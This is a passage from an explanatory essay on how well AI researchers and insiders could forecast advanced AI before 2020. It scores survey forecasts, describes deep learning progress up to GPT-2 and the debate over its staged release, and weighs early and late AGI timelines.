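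Someone briefing a legislator in 2017 could therefore have said truthfully that the median machine-learning researcher in the survey put the chance of a disaster as bad as extinction at 5%, and that nearly half wanted more safety research. The briefer could not have said that the researchers supported regulation or slower development, because Grace and colleagues had not asked about either. If asked whether the matter was urgent, the briefer would have had to say that most of these researchers thought it could wait.

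### How accurate were the 2016 forecasts?

The 2016 respondents also forecast when AI could reach 32 narrower milestones, such as winning at poker, folding laundry and writing a pop hit. Many of these forecasts concerned the next few years, so people can already check them. Levermore (2023) did so with a *Brier score*, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. For each forecast, he took the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. He squared the differences and averaged them:

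Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In the survey, a milestone counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year. Levermore therefore compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI could publicly do by February 2023, a year after the forecast date. He rounded each median forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. The calculation below uses the medians and verdicts he published.

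| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Reached | Not reached | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Levermore also estimated from the unrounded forecasts that respondents had expected about nine milestones to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had reached ten. He concluded that they had done fairly well and would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times later or sooner.

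The score is less impressive than the match between nine and ten, because a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The respondents got the overall pace roughly right, but their forecasts were little help in telling which abilities would come first. Most of their error came from six milestones that AI reached although they had given each only about a 10% chance. These included writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions and transcribing noisy speech. Meanwhile AI had not yet reached several milestones they thought at least as likely as not, such as folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game StarCraft. Levermore observed that AI had advanced faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers of 2016 had thus underestimated the abilities that made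 ChatGPT famous. Rounding exaggerates this underestimate a little, because it turned a forecast of 10% at five years and 50% at ten into a flat 10%.

The score also depends on disputed judgements. The first version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave 0.19. After readers objected, he decided that AI had not reached the StarCraft milestone but could explain its own moves in games. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores the same whatever the outcome, so the change in the overall score came entirely from the milestone on explaining moves.

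Other verdicts were debatable. Some readers thought that language models could write a good high-school essay by early 2023, while Levermore had found no convincing case of one earning high marks. He also judged that AI had not beaten professionals at every Atari game, although Zhang and colleagues count DeepMind's Agent57, from March 2020, as having reached that milestone. Reversing both verdicts would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But the survey specified that the Python system should receive only a description of the task and some examples, whereas language models had trained on large amounts of published code. If we don't count that milestone as reached, the score returns to 0.19. Levermore himself put the number of milestones reached between seven and fifteen.

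Zhang and colleagues had used a stricter standard. They left out several language milestones that AI might already have been able to reach, because they knew of nobody who had tested recent models on those tasks. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by January 2022, and they counted two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither count is much evidence that researchers in 2016 generally underestimated the pace of AI progress, at least for narrow tasks over five or six years.

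Short-range forecasting was hard even for specialists who scored their own predictions. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave his predictions about AI in 2017 a Brier score of 0.22, "slightly better than chance but not great". His questions were different from the survey's, so we can't compare his accuracy with that of its respondents. He did best on subjects he knew and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable an area seemed.

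In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when a person expected the milestones and when they expected HLMI. Someone could therefore be right about milestones such as poker and Python without having any special insight into when HLMI would arrive. Levermore's results help us assess the forecasters, but they appeared in 2023, so nobody could have used them in 2016 to decide how far to trust the surveys.

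### What could a careful reader conclude at the time?

In 2016, only the first of these five surveys, Müller and Bostrom's, had published its results. Many of its respondents came from AGI conferences, so a careful reader would have moved the median from 2040 towards 2050, the median among the most cited authors. There was less reason to adjust the 10% date, which was 2024 for the most cited authors and 2022 for the whole sample. Müller and Bostrom warned against relying on any of these dates. They had set out to "gauge the perception", not to make well-founded predictions, and they noted that forecasts tend to put AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made.

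By 2019 there were three more surveys, larger or broader than the earlier ones. The median forecast for human-level AI was near 2060 in two of them, and 2043 or 2068 in the third, depending on how many tasks AI had to master. Someone reading the surveys then could fairly conclude that AI researchers thought human-level AI was more likely to be decades away than close, but not that it would arrive around 2060, because a different wording of the question gave a date in the 22nd century. The surveys also didn't support a belief that it would never come, since only 4% of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%.

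Estimates of the chance of early arrival were even less certain, but almost every version of the question produced a substantial one. Respondents asked directly about HLMI put the date by which it had a 10% chance of arriving between about 9 and 20 years ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents put that date 10 years ahead for AI that could do 90% of tasks and 25 years ahead for 99%. Only the job-by-job wording made the chance of early arrival negligible, and anyone relying on it would have had to explain why it deserved more trust than all the others. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was therefore in line with what surveyed researchers believed and required no private insight. But the surveys were also compatible with a true figure of 2% or 25%, and what someone ought to do could depend on which of these she believed.

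Repeating the survey did little to reduce this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method and got an even chance of HLMI by 2058, compared with 2060 for the researchers surveyed in 2019. Among the 49 people who answered in both years, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but a shift that large could be due to chance in such a small group. Over the same three years, the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of new language models. Researchers in late 2019 had noticed that machines were getting better at writing, but they did not take this as a sign that human-level AI was closer.

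## What did the progress of deep learning up to GPT-2 show at the time?

Between 2012 and early 2019, AI systems went from labelling photographs to writing passable news stories. This was good reason to expect that deep learning, the method behind nearly all of this progress, would keep improving and spread to new tasks. It was much less clear whether the method would lead to AGI, and people who had read the same results disagreed about that.

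### From photographs to Go

Deep learning trains a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations. The network's settings, called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to bring its outputs closer to the right ones.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition to identify objects in photographs. Given five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed about 15% of the pictures and the runner-up missed 26%. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the training took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) AlexNet showed that neural networks, a decades-old idea, could beat hand-designed methods given enough examples and computing power, but it could only sort pictures into categories that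 people had chosen.

A year later DeepMind presented a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The same design worked on several games without anyone programming in the rules, which was some evidence of generality. But the network had to be trained separately for each game, and skill at one didn't carry over to the next. OpenAI estimated that the training took about a two-hundredth as much computation as AlexNet's, so progress didn't always require more computation.

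The board game Go was a clearer test of forecasts. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Extrapolating from past programs had given a date several years too late, so anyone who used similar extrapolations to forecast AGI had reason to widen their range of dates. But one surprise couldn't show that forecasts for other abilities were also too late.

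AlphaGo had first learned from 160,000 games between people. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, learned only by playing against itself. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), it took about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of continuous play. The system could practise this much because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and determine the winner immediately. Nobody had a comparable simulator for running a company or doing scientific research.

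In June 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, a network design for translating text. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every other word in the passage is to that word. It can do this for many words at once, which suits chips that work in parallel. OpenAI estimated that training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days of computation, while AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much. The Transformer later became the basis of GPT-2 and ChatGPT, but in 2017 it was a good result in machine translation. Someone following AI through the news would have had far more reason to remember AlphaGo.

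### Driverless cars, brittle systems and Marcus's critique

Other evidence suggested progress would be slow. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none had done so by early 2019. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, but with staff in the cars to take over if necessary. A car that drives well nearly all the time is still unsafe if it fails in rare situations, so impressive demonstrations could come many years before a useful product.

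Researchers building the most capable systems acknowledged similar weaknesses. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, described existing systems as "brittle" and as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". It cited studies of how programs that caption pictures, answer questions about a text or classify images behave erratically. One of these studies examined how easily familiar objects in strange poses fool image classifiers.

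The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a broader case in January 2018, arguing in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning needs far more data than people do, transfers poorly to new problems, and has trouble with open-ended reasoning and with telling causes from correlations. He didn't want researchers to abandon it, but thought they would have to combine it with other methods to reach general intelligence. If he was right, deep learning's successes were a poor guide to when AGI would arrive, because some of the necessary ideas did not exist yet. A new system that did tasks it hadn't been trained for would be evidence against his claim about transfer.

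### The growth of computing power

The estimates above come from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018. According to the analysis, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. Had it doubled every two years, as in Moore's Law, it would have grown sevenfold.

Better chips explained only part of this. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and from their employers' willingness to pay. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would soon end. It also concluded that policymakers should prepare for much more capable systems instead of "belatedly reacting to them". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's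 chief technology officer, told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years.

Within two months Ryan Carey, writing for AI Impacts, calculated how long anyone could afford this growth in computing power. He estimated that the computing for AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. At the current rate, the largest experiments would use ten times as much computing power every year or so, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Their cost would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon, in about four years, and $200 billion in five or six. The latter was 1% of the US economy, about the share the country had spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four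 years. Carey concluded that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

But the trend could still go a long way before it ended. Carey compared it with the computing power needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, reasoning that a machine that learned as efficiently as a child might need about that much to become as capable as an adult. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. The lowest was 200, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed without coming close to an adult's range of abilities. The highest was 70 trillion, far out of reach. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, so the comparison made AGI in the early 2020s conceivable but didn't show how likely it was. It was also a large assumption that a machine would learn as efficiently as a child, given how many games AlphaGo Zero had needed.

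Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, took the same data as a reason to expect less progress. Someone in 2018 who assumed that computing power was growing at the pace of Moore's Law would have credited six years of progress to about three doublings. OpenAI's analysis showed that it had taken about eighteen, so each doubling had achieved much less than she thought. She should also expect progress to slow, because spending could not keep rising at that rate. Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields, such as drug development, see rapidly growing research costs as a bad sign. He allowed that the optimistic reading might be right if AI reached some threshold, such as the computing power of a brain, before spending hit its limit. But he thought it very hard to argue convincingly both that the threshold was close and that reaching it would be nearly enough.

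Both arguments are based on the same figures but differ on whether such a threshold exists and where it lies. An observer who couldn't resolve this had reason to assign more probability to both early and late dates for AGI. If rapid growth in computing power could produce AGI, it would probably do so within about ten years. If not, progress might be slower after that. Garfinkel last revised his post on 9 February 2019, five days before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

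### How GPT-2 worked

GPT-2 is a *language model*, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text. After "The capital of France is", a good language model gives "Paris" a high probability. In training, the network receives real text and calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, called a token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly, to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

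p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, s₂ the second and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". To generate text, the program picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text, but predicting text well sometimes requires other skills, such as translating or answering questions. If a web page quotes a French sentence and then gives its meaning in English, a model that can translate some French will predict the English words better. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way.

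OpenAI's researchers collected 8 million web pages linked from the social media site Reddit, keeping only links that had received at least three points from users, as a rough check on quality. They then trained four Transformers of different sizes on this text. The largest, which they called GPT-2, had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT, released in 2018.

### GPT-2's results

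Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 *zero-shot*, meaning without training it on the tested tasks. It beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling. On the broader tasks in the table, its performance ranged from good to nearly useless. The scores for comprehension, summaries and translation are standard measures of overlap with human answers, and the other scores are percentages.

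| Task | GPT-2 | Best earlier or specialised system | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the last word of a long passage | 63.2 | 59.2 | People: over 95 |
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7 | 63.7 | People: over 92 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | Nearly 89 | People: 89 |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 32.8 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
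| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 | |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1 | 30 to 50 | Always giving the commonest answer: 1.0 |

Even GPT-2's strong results were weaker than they look. On the last-word test, it scored 52.7%, which rose to 63.2% when the researchers excluded very common words from its answers. The pronoun test had only 273 puzzles. In reading comprehension, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions, but it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

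GPT-2's summaries of articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random, and they confused details such as how many cars had crashed. Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize by adding "TL;DR:", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", after each article. Without that prompt the score fell by 6.4 points, so GPT-2 had learned from ordinary web pages that a summary tends to follow those letters.

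The translations were poor too, but Radford and colleagues were surprised to get any. They had tried to remove foreign-language pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier systems of this kind typically used. They called the zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. But even a bad translation was evidence about Marcus's claim, because nobody had set out to teach the program French.

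The four models' scores also improved with size. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Parameters (millions) | Last word of a passage, accuracy | Missing nouns in children's books, accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 |
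| 345 | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 |
| 762 | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 |

The paper describes this improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same amount. The table only partly supports this, and both sceptics and enthusiasts could have cited it. Perplexity fell by 15% to 20% for each doubling, with no sign of slowing. Accuracy on the last word of a passage rose by about six points per doubling at first, then four, then three. Accuracy on missing nouns had stopped rising, though at 93% there was little room left for improvement.

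Two other findings supported the enthusiast's view. The models' predictions were still improving when training stopped, so none of the models had learned all it could from the 8 million pages. Copying from the training text also explained little of the success. When the researchers left out every passage in the last-word test that overlapped with the training pages, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

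### The staged release and the dispute

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, spam or abuse on a large scale, and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing the next size up and sharing the larger ones with selected partners to study the risks. It released the third size in August and still planned to release the largest within a few months. According to a later account, Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, two master's students had built an open copy by August, and OpenAI released the full model by November.

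In the February announcement, OpenAI also came close to asking governments for specific policies. It said they should consider monitoring the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, and measuring how fast its capabilities were growing. A footnote suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. The press paid far more attention to the idea that the model was too dangerous to release.

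Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, called the results "interesting but not surprising" in a post available through Zeus News. He thought dozens of equally strong labs could have produced the same thing within a month or two. He agreed that machine-written text carried some risk, but accused OpenAI of mixing publicity with a shallow discussion of dangers, and noted that the *Guardian* had told readers in a headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that journalists had seen results from the large model before publication, but no researcher he knew of had.

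His complaint matters because, for the first months, most outsiders could judge the full model only from OpenAI's own paper and samples. OpenAI said that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. Hugh Zhang of Stanford examined the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). The story gives the animals a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. Sarah Constantin found the same contradiction, and others, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She argued that people who skim don't notice such errors, so a text can seem much more intelligent than it is.

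Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the methods behind such models, defended the public's amazement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed with academic critics that the model contained no real leap in technique. He still thought it was "qualitatively different" from anything before it, because in the history of technology the hard part had often been showing that something was possible. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

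The blogger Scott Alexander, who had many readers in the AI safety community, argued that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence. He reasoned that intelligence consists largely of predicting what comes next, and that GPT-2 had acquired several skills just by learning to predict text. But he compared the best AI of 2019 to a brain running at 5% of its capacity, in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily.

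On LessWrong, a forum popular in the AI safety community, the user Gurkenglas went further in *Implications of GPT-2*, suggesting that a future version might imitate human conversation well enough to stand in for AI safety researchers and help solve their problem. Another user replied that GPT-2 probably couldn't even sort the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2. A third pointed out that anyone could try this on the small public model, which produced lists "somewhat more sorted than not".

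From that result, one camp could correctly say that the program had learned something about order without being trained to sort, and the other that it still couldn't sort reliably. Whether to call this the beginning of reasoning or an imitation of it depended on what a larger model would do.

### What could GPT-2 establish before the scaling laws?

The idea that larger models trained on more data do better was in print before OpenAI published a law relating the size of language models to their performance in January 2020. Radford and colleagues cited a thorough 2017 study of it by Hestness and others, and presented their own results as noisier evidence of a similar trend in larger models. In February 2019 OpenAI wrote that it expected further gains from more computing power and data, and called this a hypothesis.

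Some people already thought it obvious that larger models would perform better. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written soon after the announcement, warned that this was easy to say in retrospect. It suggested that a colleague shown GPT-2's unicorn story a day before the announcement probably would not have believed a machine had written it.

The GPT-2 paper compared four models, the largest about 13 times the size of the smallest, which was too little evidence to show how long performance would keep improving with size. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model. If another thirteenfold increase in size multiplied the score by 5.3 again, the next model would answer about 22% correctly and approach the specialised systems of the day. If the increase only added the same number of percentage points again, the model would answer about 7%,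 still too few to be useful. Readers could not tell from the paper which to expect, let alone whether a model that made fewer errors in predicting text would eventually be able to plan or reason scientifically.

In 2019, people could work out that a company could afford to test a much larger language model than GPT-2. Howard estimated that training GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 in rented computing power, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Carey had estimated $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. By these rough estimates, a company could spend a hundred times as much on a language model as OpenAI apparently had, and still spend no more than DeepMind had already spent on a board game. The argument that growth in computing power could not last did not rule out that experiment.

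## Who expected advanced AI sooner, and how strong was their evidence?

By early 2019 several people close to the research had said publicly that advanced AI might arrive within about twenty years, or at least sooner than most people expected. They included the head of the AI safety community's largest funder, staff at MIRI and two founders of OpenAI. Few of them gave a probability.

The oldest of these forecasts was Shane Legg's, which Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), shortly before Legg co-founded DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, explained his reasoning most fully, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its researchers had moved towards earlier dates. In June 2018, Greg Brockman told two House subcommittees what OpenAI expected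 (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) covered a speech that November by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI's staff also voted every year on when AGI would arrive.

| Who | When | What they expected | How soon, and how likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036 |
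| Karnofsky | May 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| MIRI | April 2017 | AGI | "Moderately higher" chance before 2035 than a year or two earlier |
| Brockman | June 2018 | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Possibly "sooner than commonly expected" |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2018 | AGI | "A serious possibility" in the near term |
| OpenAI staff | Reported in 2020 | AGI | Half thought it likely within 15 years |

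The staff vote implies a median of about 2035, roughly 25 years earlier than the median among researchers surveyed in late 2019. Karnofsky's estimate was in line with the surveys.

### How Karnofsky reached 10%

Karnofsky counted AI as transformative if it met any of three conditions. The first was that it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had. The second was that it could do, at a similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third was that it could have equally large effects when used for surveillance or war. AI could meet any of these conditions before it matched people at everything, so the estimate was for something easier to achieve than AGI.

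Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys, because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied mainly on long discussions with three young researchers who were also close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The group found no clear sign that these problems would need many separate breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, either of which would have made the early arrival of advanced AI look unlikely. They thought that improvements to deep learning might solve many of the problems. Karnofsky concluded that one to three further advances as general as deep learning might be enough. Together, the researchers' views suggested a chance of 10% or more that advanced AI would arrive within twenty years.

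Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%. He also said what would have lowered his own estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems. To show that he did not give 10% to everything he couldn't rule out, he gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

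But few outsiders could check the argument, because the list was unpublished and many of the conversations were confidential. Karnofsky wrote that he could not realistically hope to convince readers, and that the group might have overlooked many problems.

Open Philanthropy's later report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* reached a similar number without inside knowledge. It estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 from comparisons with other research goals and from the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. Its central estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

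A simplified version shows how such a method works. Suppose someone in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the first year. Each year without AGI should make her think the problem harder. In the simplest model of this kind, the chance of success within the next *k* years, after *n* years of failure, is

k ÷ (99 + n + k)

After 64 years of failure, the chance for the following 16 years is 16 ÷ (99 + 64 + 16), or about 9%. Starting at 0.1% would change the 99 to 999 and the answer to 1.5%, so the result depends heavily on a starting guess that nobody can check. The report also came too late to inform plans made before 2020, and it isn't a fully independent confirmation because it uses 2036 partly to allow a comparison with Karnofsky. Still, it suggests that 10% was a reasonable estimate for someone without contacts in the laboratories.

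### The arguments from MIRI and OpenAI

MIRI gave four examples of what had changed its researchers' minds. AI research was attracting more funding and talent, leading groups now named AGI as their goal, and those groups looked more profitable. The fourth example was AlphaGo, which had used fairly general methods and a lot of computing power to overtake the best professionals within months. MIRI inferred that other human abilities might also need fewer new ideas than people had thought, but success at one board game was limited evidence for that.

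MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, and together they still assigned a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035. They published no figure, so readers couldn't tell whether their average had risen from, say, 10% to 15% or from 30% to 40%, and would have had good reason to respond differently to each.

Brockman argued that data and computing power were becoming less of an obstacle. Programs could learn from free, plentiful text or generate their own experience in simulations, and more than 45 start-ups were designing new AI hardware. But he told Congress that OpenAI did not know whether this would be enough for AGI, and that it would be unwise to be too confident either way. "Sooner than commonly expected" was a modest claim, since the median forecast in the largest recent survey was 2061 and even 2050 would have been sooner. At the same hearing, the chief scientist of the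 Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, replied that many people in the industry were mildly sceptical about how soon general AI would appear, according to IPWatchdog (2018).

Sutskever's evidence was also public. According to Synced, he cited a fall in the error rate for classifying photographs from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016, and a rise in a standard score for English-to-French translation from 37 to 45 in four years. He also cited realistic generated images, victories in games and the 300,000-fold growth in computing power. This evidence showed that deep learning had repeatedly overcome obstacles people thought insurmountable, but it couldn't establish that deep learning would overcome the remaining ones, such as reasoning and abstraction. Sutskever didn't guarantee that it would.

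### Legg's forecast by 2019

Legg's forecast had been public for ten years by 2019, so people could check some of his related claims. According to Al Fin, Legg assumed that computers capable of a billion billion operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. In late 2019 the world's fastest supercomputer reached about 15% of that speed on the standard test. At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 separate programs had learned a basic form of each ability, but nobody had shown one system that combined them.

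Legg had been too optimistic about hardware and partly right about software. That was a respectable record, but it gave little reason to prefer his date of 2028 to the date of 2061 from a survey.

Legg's forecast also depends heavily on how AGI is defined. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected it to take another three to six years to reach "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. His date has hardly moved since 2009, but it now refers to the easier of these two targets.

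### Informed people who expected a long wait

People with similar experience expected AGI to take far longer. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning team, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky quoted the remark but could not find a systematic argument for a timeline that long.

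The economist Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he wrote that a typical answer was 5% to 10%. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries in total. Hanson asked people about work they knew at first hand, which the large surveys mostly didn't do. But his estimate assumes that progress will continue at a steady pace and that researchers can tell how much remains to be done. Much of the period he asked about also came before deep learning took off.

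Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year, which made his errors easier to check than most people's. He expected no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and did not expect to live to see one with a real understanding of its own existence. In 2019, someone could not have decided whom to believe by comparing credentials, since Brooks had built more robots than anyone at OpenAI and Sutskever had helped to create the network that began the deep learning boom.

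### What insiders knew

In July 2017 Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI published only years later, that there was reason to believe AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". That was more specific than anything in Synced's account of his speech. A large company could afford that much, whereas the public had only enormously varied estimates of what a brain-sized computation might cost. But OpenAI's leaders were discussing how to pay for hardware at the time, so a manageable total was also convenient for them.

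Private forecasts were not always better informed than public ones. In February 2016 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in another of these emails that he was surprised the AI community was taking so long, because the problem didn't "sound super hard". He thought DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, though it might not pass 50% within two or three years. Later that year he promised a driverless trip across America, a promise he did not keep.

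The votes at OpenAI are harder to dismiss, since the staff had seen the company's experiments. But according to Hao, the staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely. People who thought AGI was centuries away were also unlikely to join a company that existed to build it, or to attend the AGI conferences where respondents gave Müller and Bostrom some of the earliest predicted dates in their survey.

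The early forecasts were also less independent than they look. Amodei advised Karnofsky in 2016, then led the analysis of computing power that Brockman cited to Congress and Sutskever used in his speech. MIRI aimed to exchange ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Agreement among people who regularly talk to each other is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

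### Whom should people have believed?

None of the forecasts above mentioned anything like ChatGPT, though its release made the early forecasters look prescient. The dates they gave, 2028, 2035 and 2036, are still in the future. Even if AGI arrives by those dates, a correct forecast will be weak evidence of insight.

Suppose 100 people forecast when AGI will arrive, and ten of them understand the subject unusually well while the other 90 are guessing. AGI then arrives early, as six of the ten and 18 of the guessers expected. Only six of the 24 people who were right understood the subject unusually well. If we know only that a forecaster was right, we should therefore raise our estimate that she was one of the ten from 10% to 25%. We can make this update only after AGI arrives.

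We also tend to forget the people who expected advanced AI too soon. Josh Hall, the writer on nanotechnology and AI from whom Al Fin had learned of Legg's forecast, predicted in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade. If that had happened, critics would now be asking why nobody listened to him.

A record of earlier forecasts would have helped people in 2019 decide whom to trust, but few forecasters kept one. Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, predicted each year how much progress it would make in five areas of its research, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 2015 and 2016, he was exactly right on five of ten predictions. He missed the others by one to three points, including some in areas where his own staff were working.

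Brundage kept a more useful record, because his predictions concerned the whole field. His Brier score for 2017 was 0.22, barely better than guessing, or 0.21 without a minor prediction he had meant to leave out. All his errors were overestimates of progress, partly because several of his predictions were only about whether AI would pass a certain level, so they could not show that he had underestimated it.

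Brundage blamed two of the errors, on speech recognition and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, on trusting a few experts who were optimistic about AI progress. He suspected that his social circle had made this more likely, because he spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, and some of them worried because they thought AI was advancing quickly. The same could have happened to Karnofsky, who acknowledged that relying on three friends carried risks. Brundage's result, available from January 2018, was a warning about forming an opinion this way, though it doesn't show that Karnofsky's friends were wrong.

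He made three predictions about average scores on Atari games by extending a trend on a graph. All three came true, but only because researchers had used far more computing power than before. He said all three could have counted as failures if he had compared only systems with similar resources, which would have made his overall score about 0.30, worse than guessing. The results supported both OpenAI's view that computing power was driving progress and Garfinkel's worry about how much computing power each advance required.

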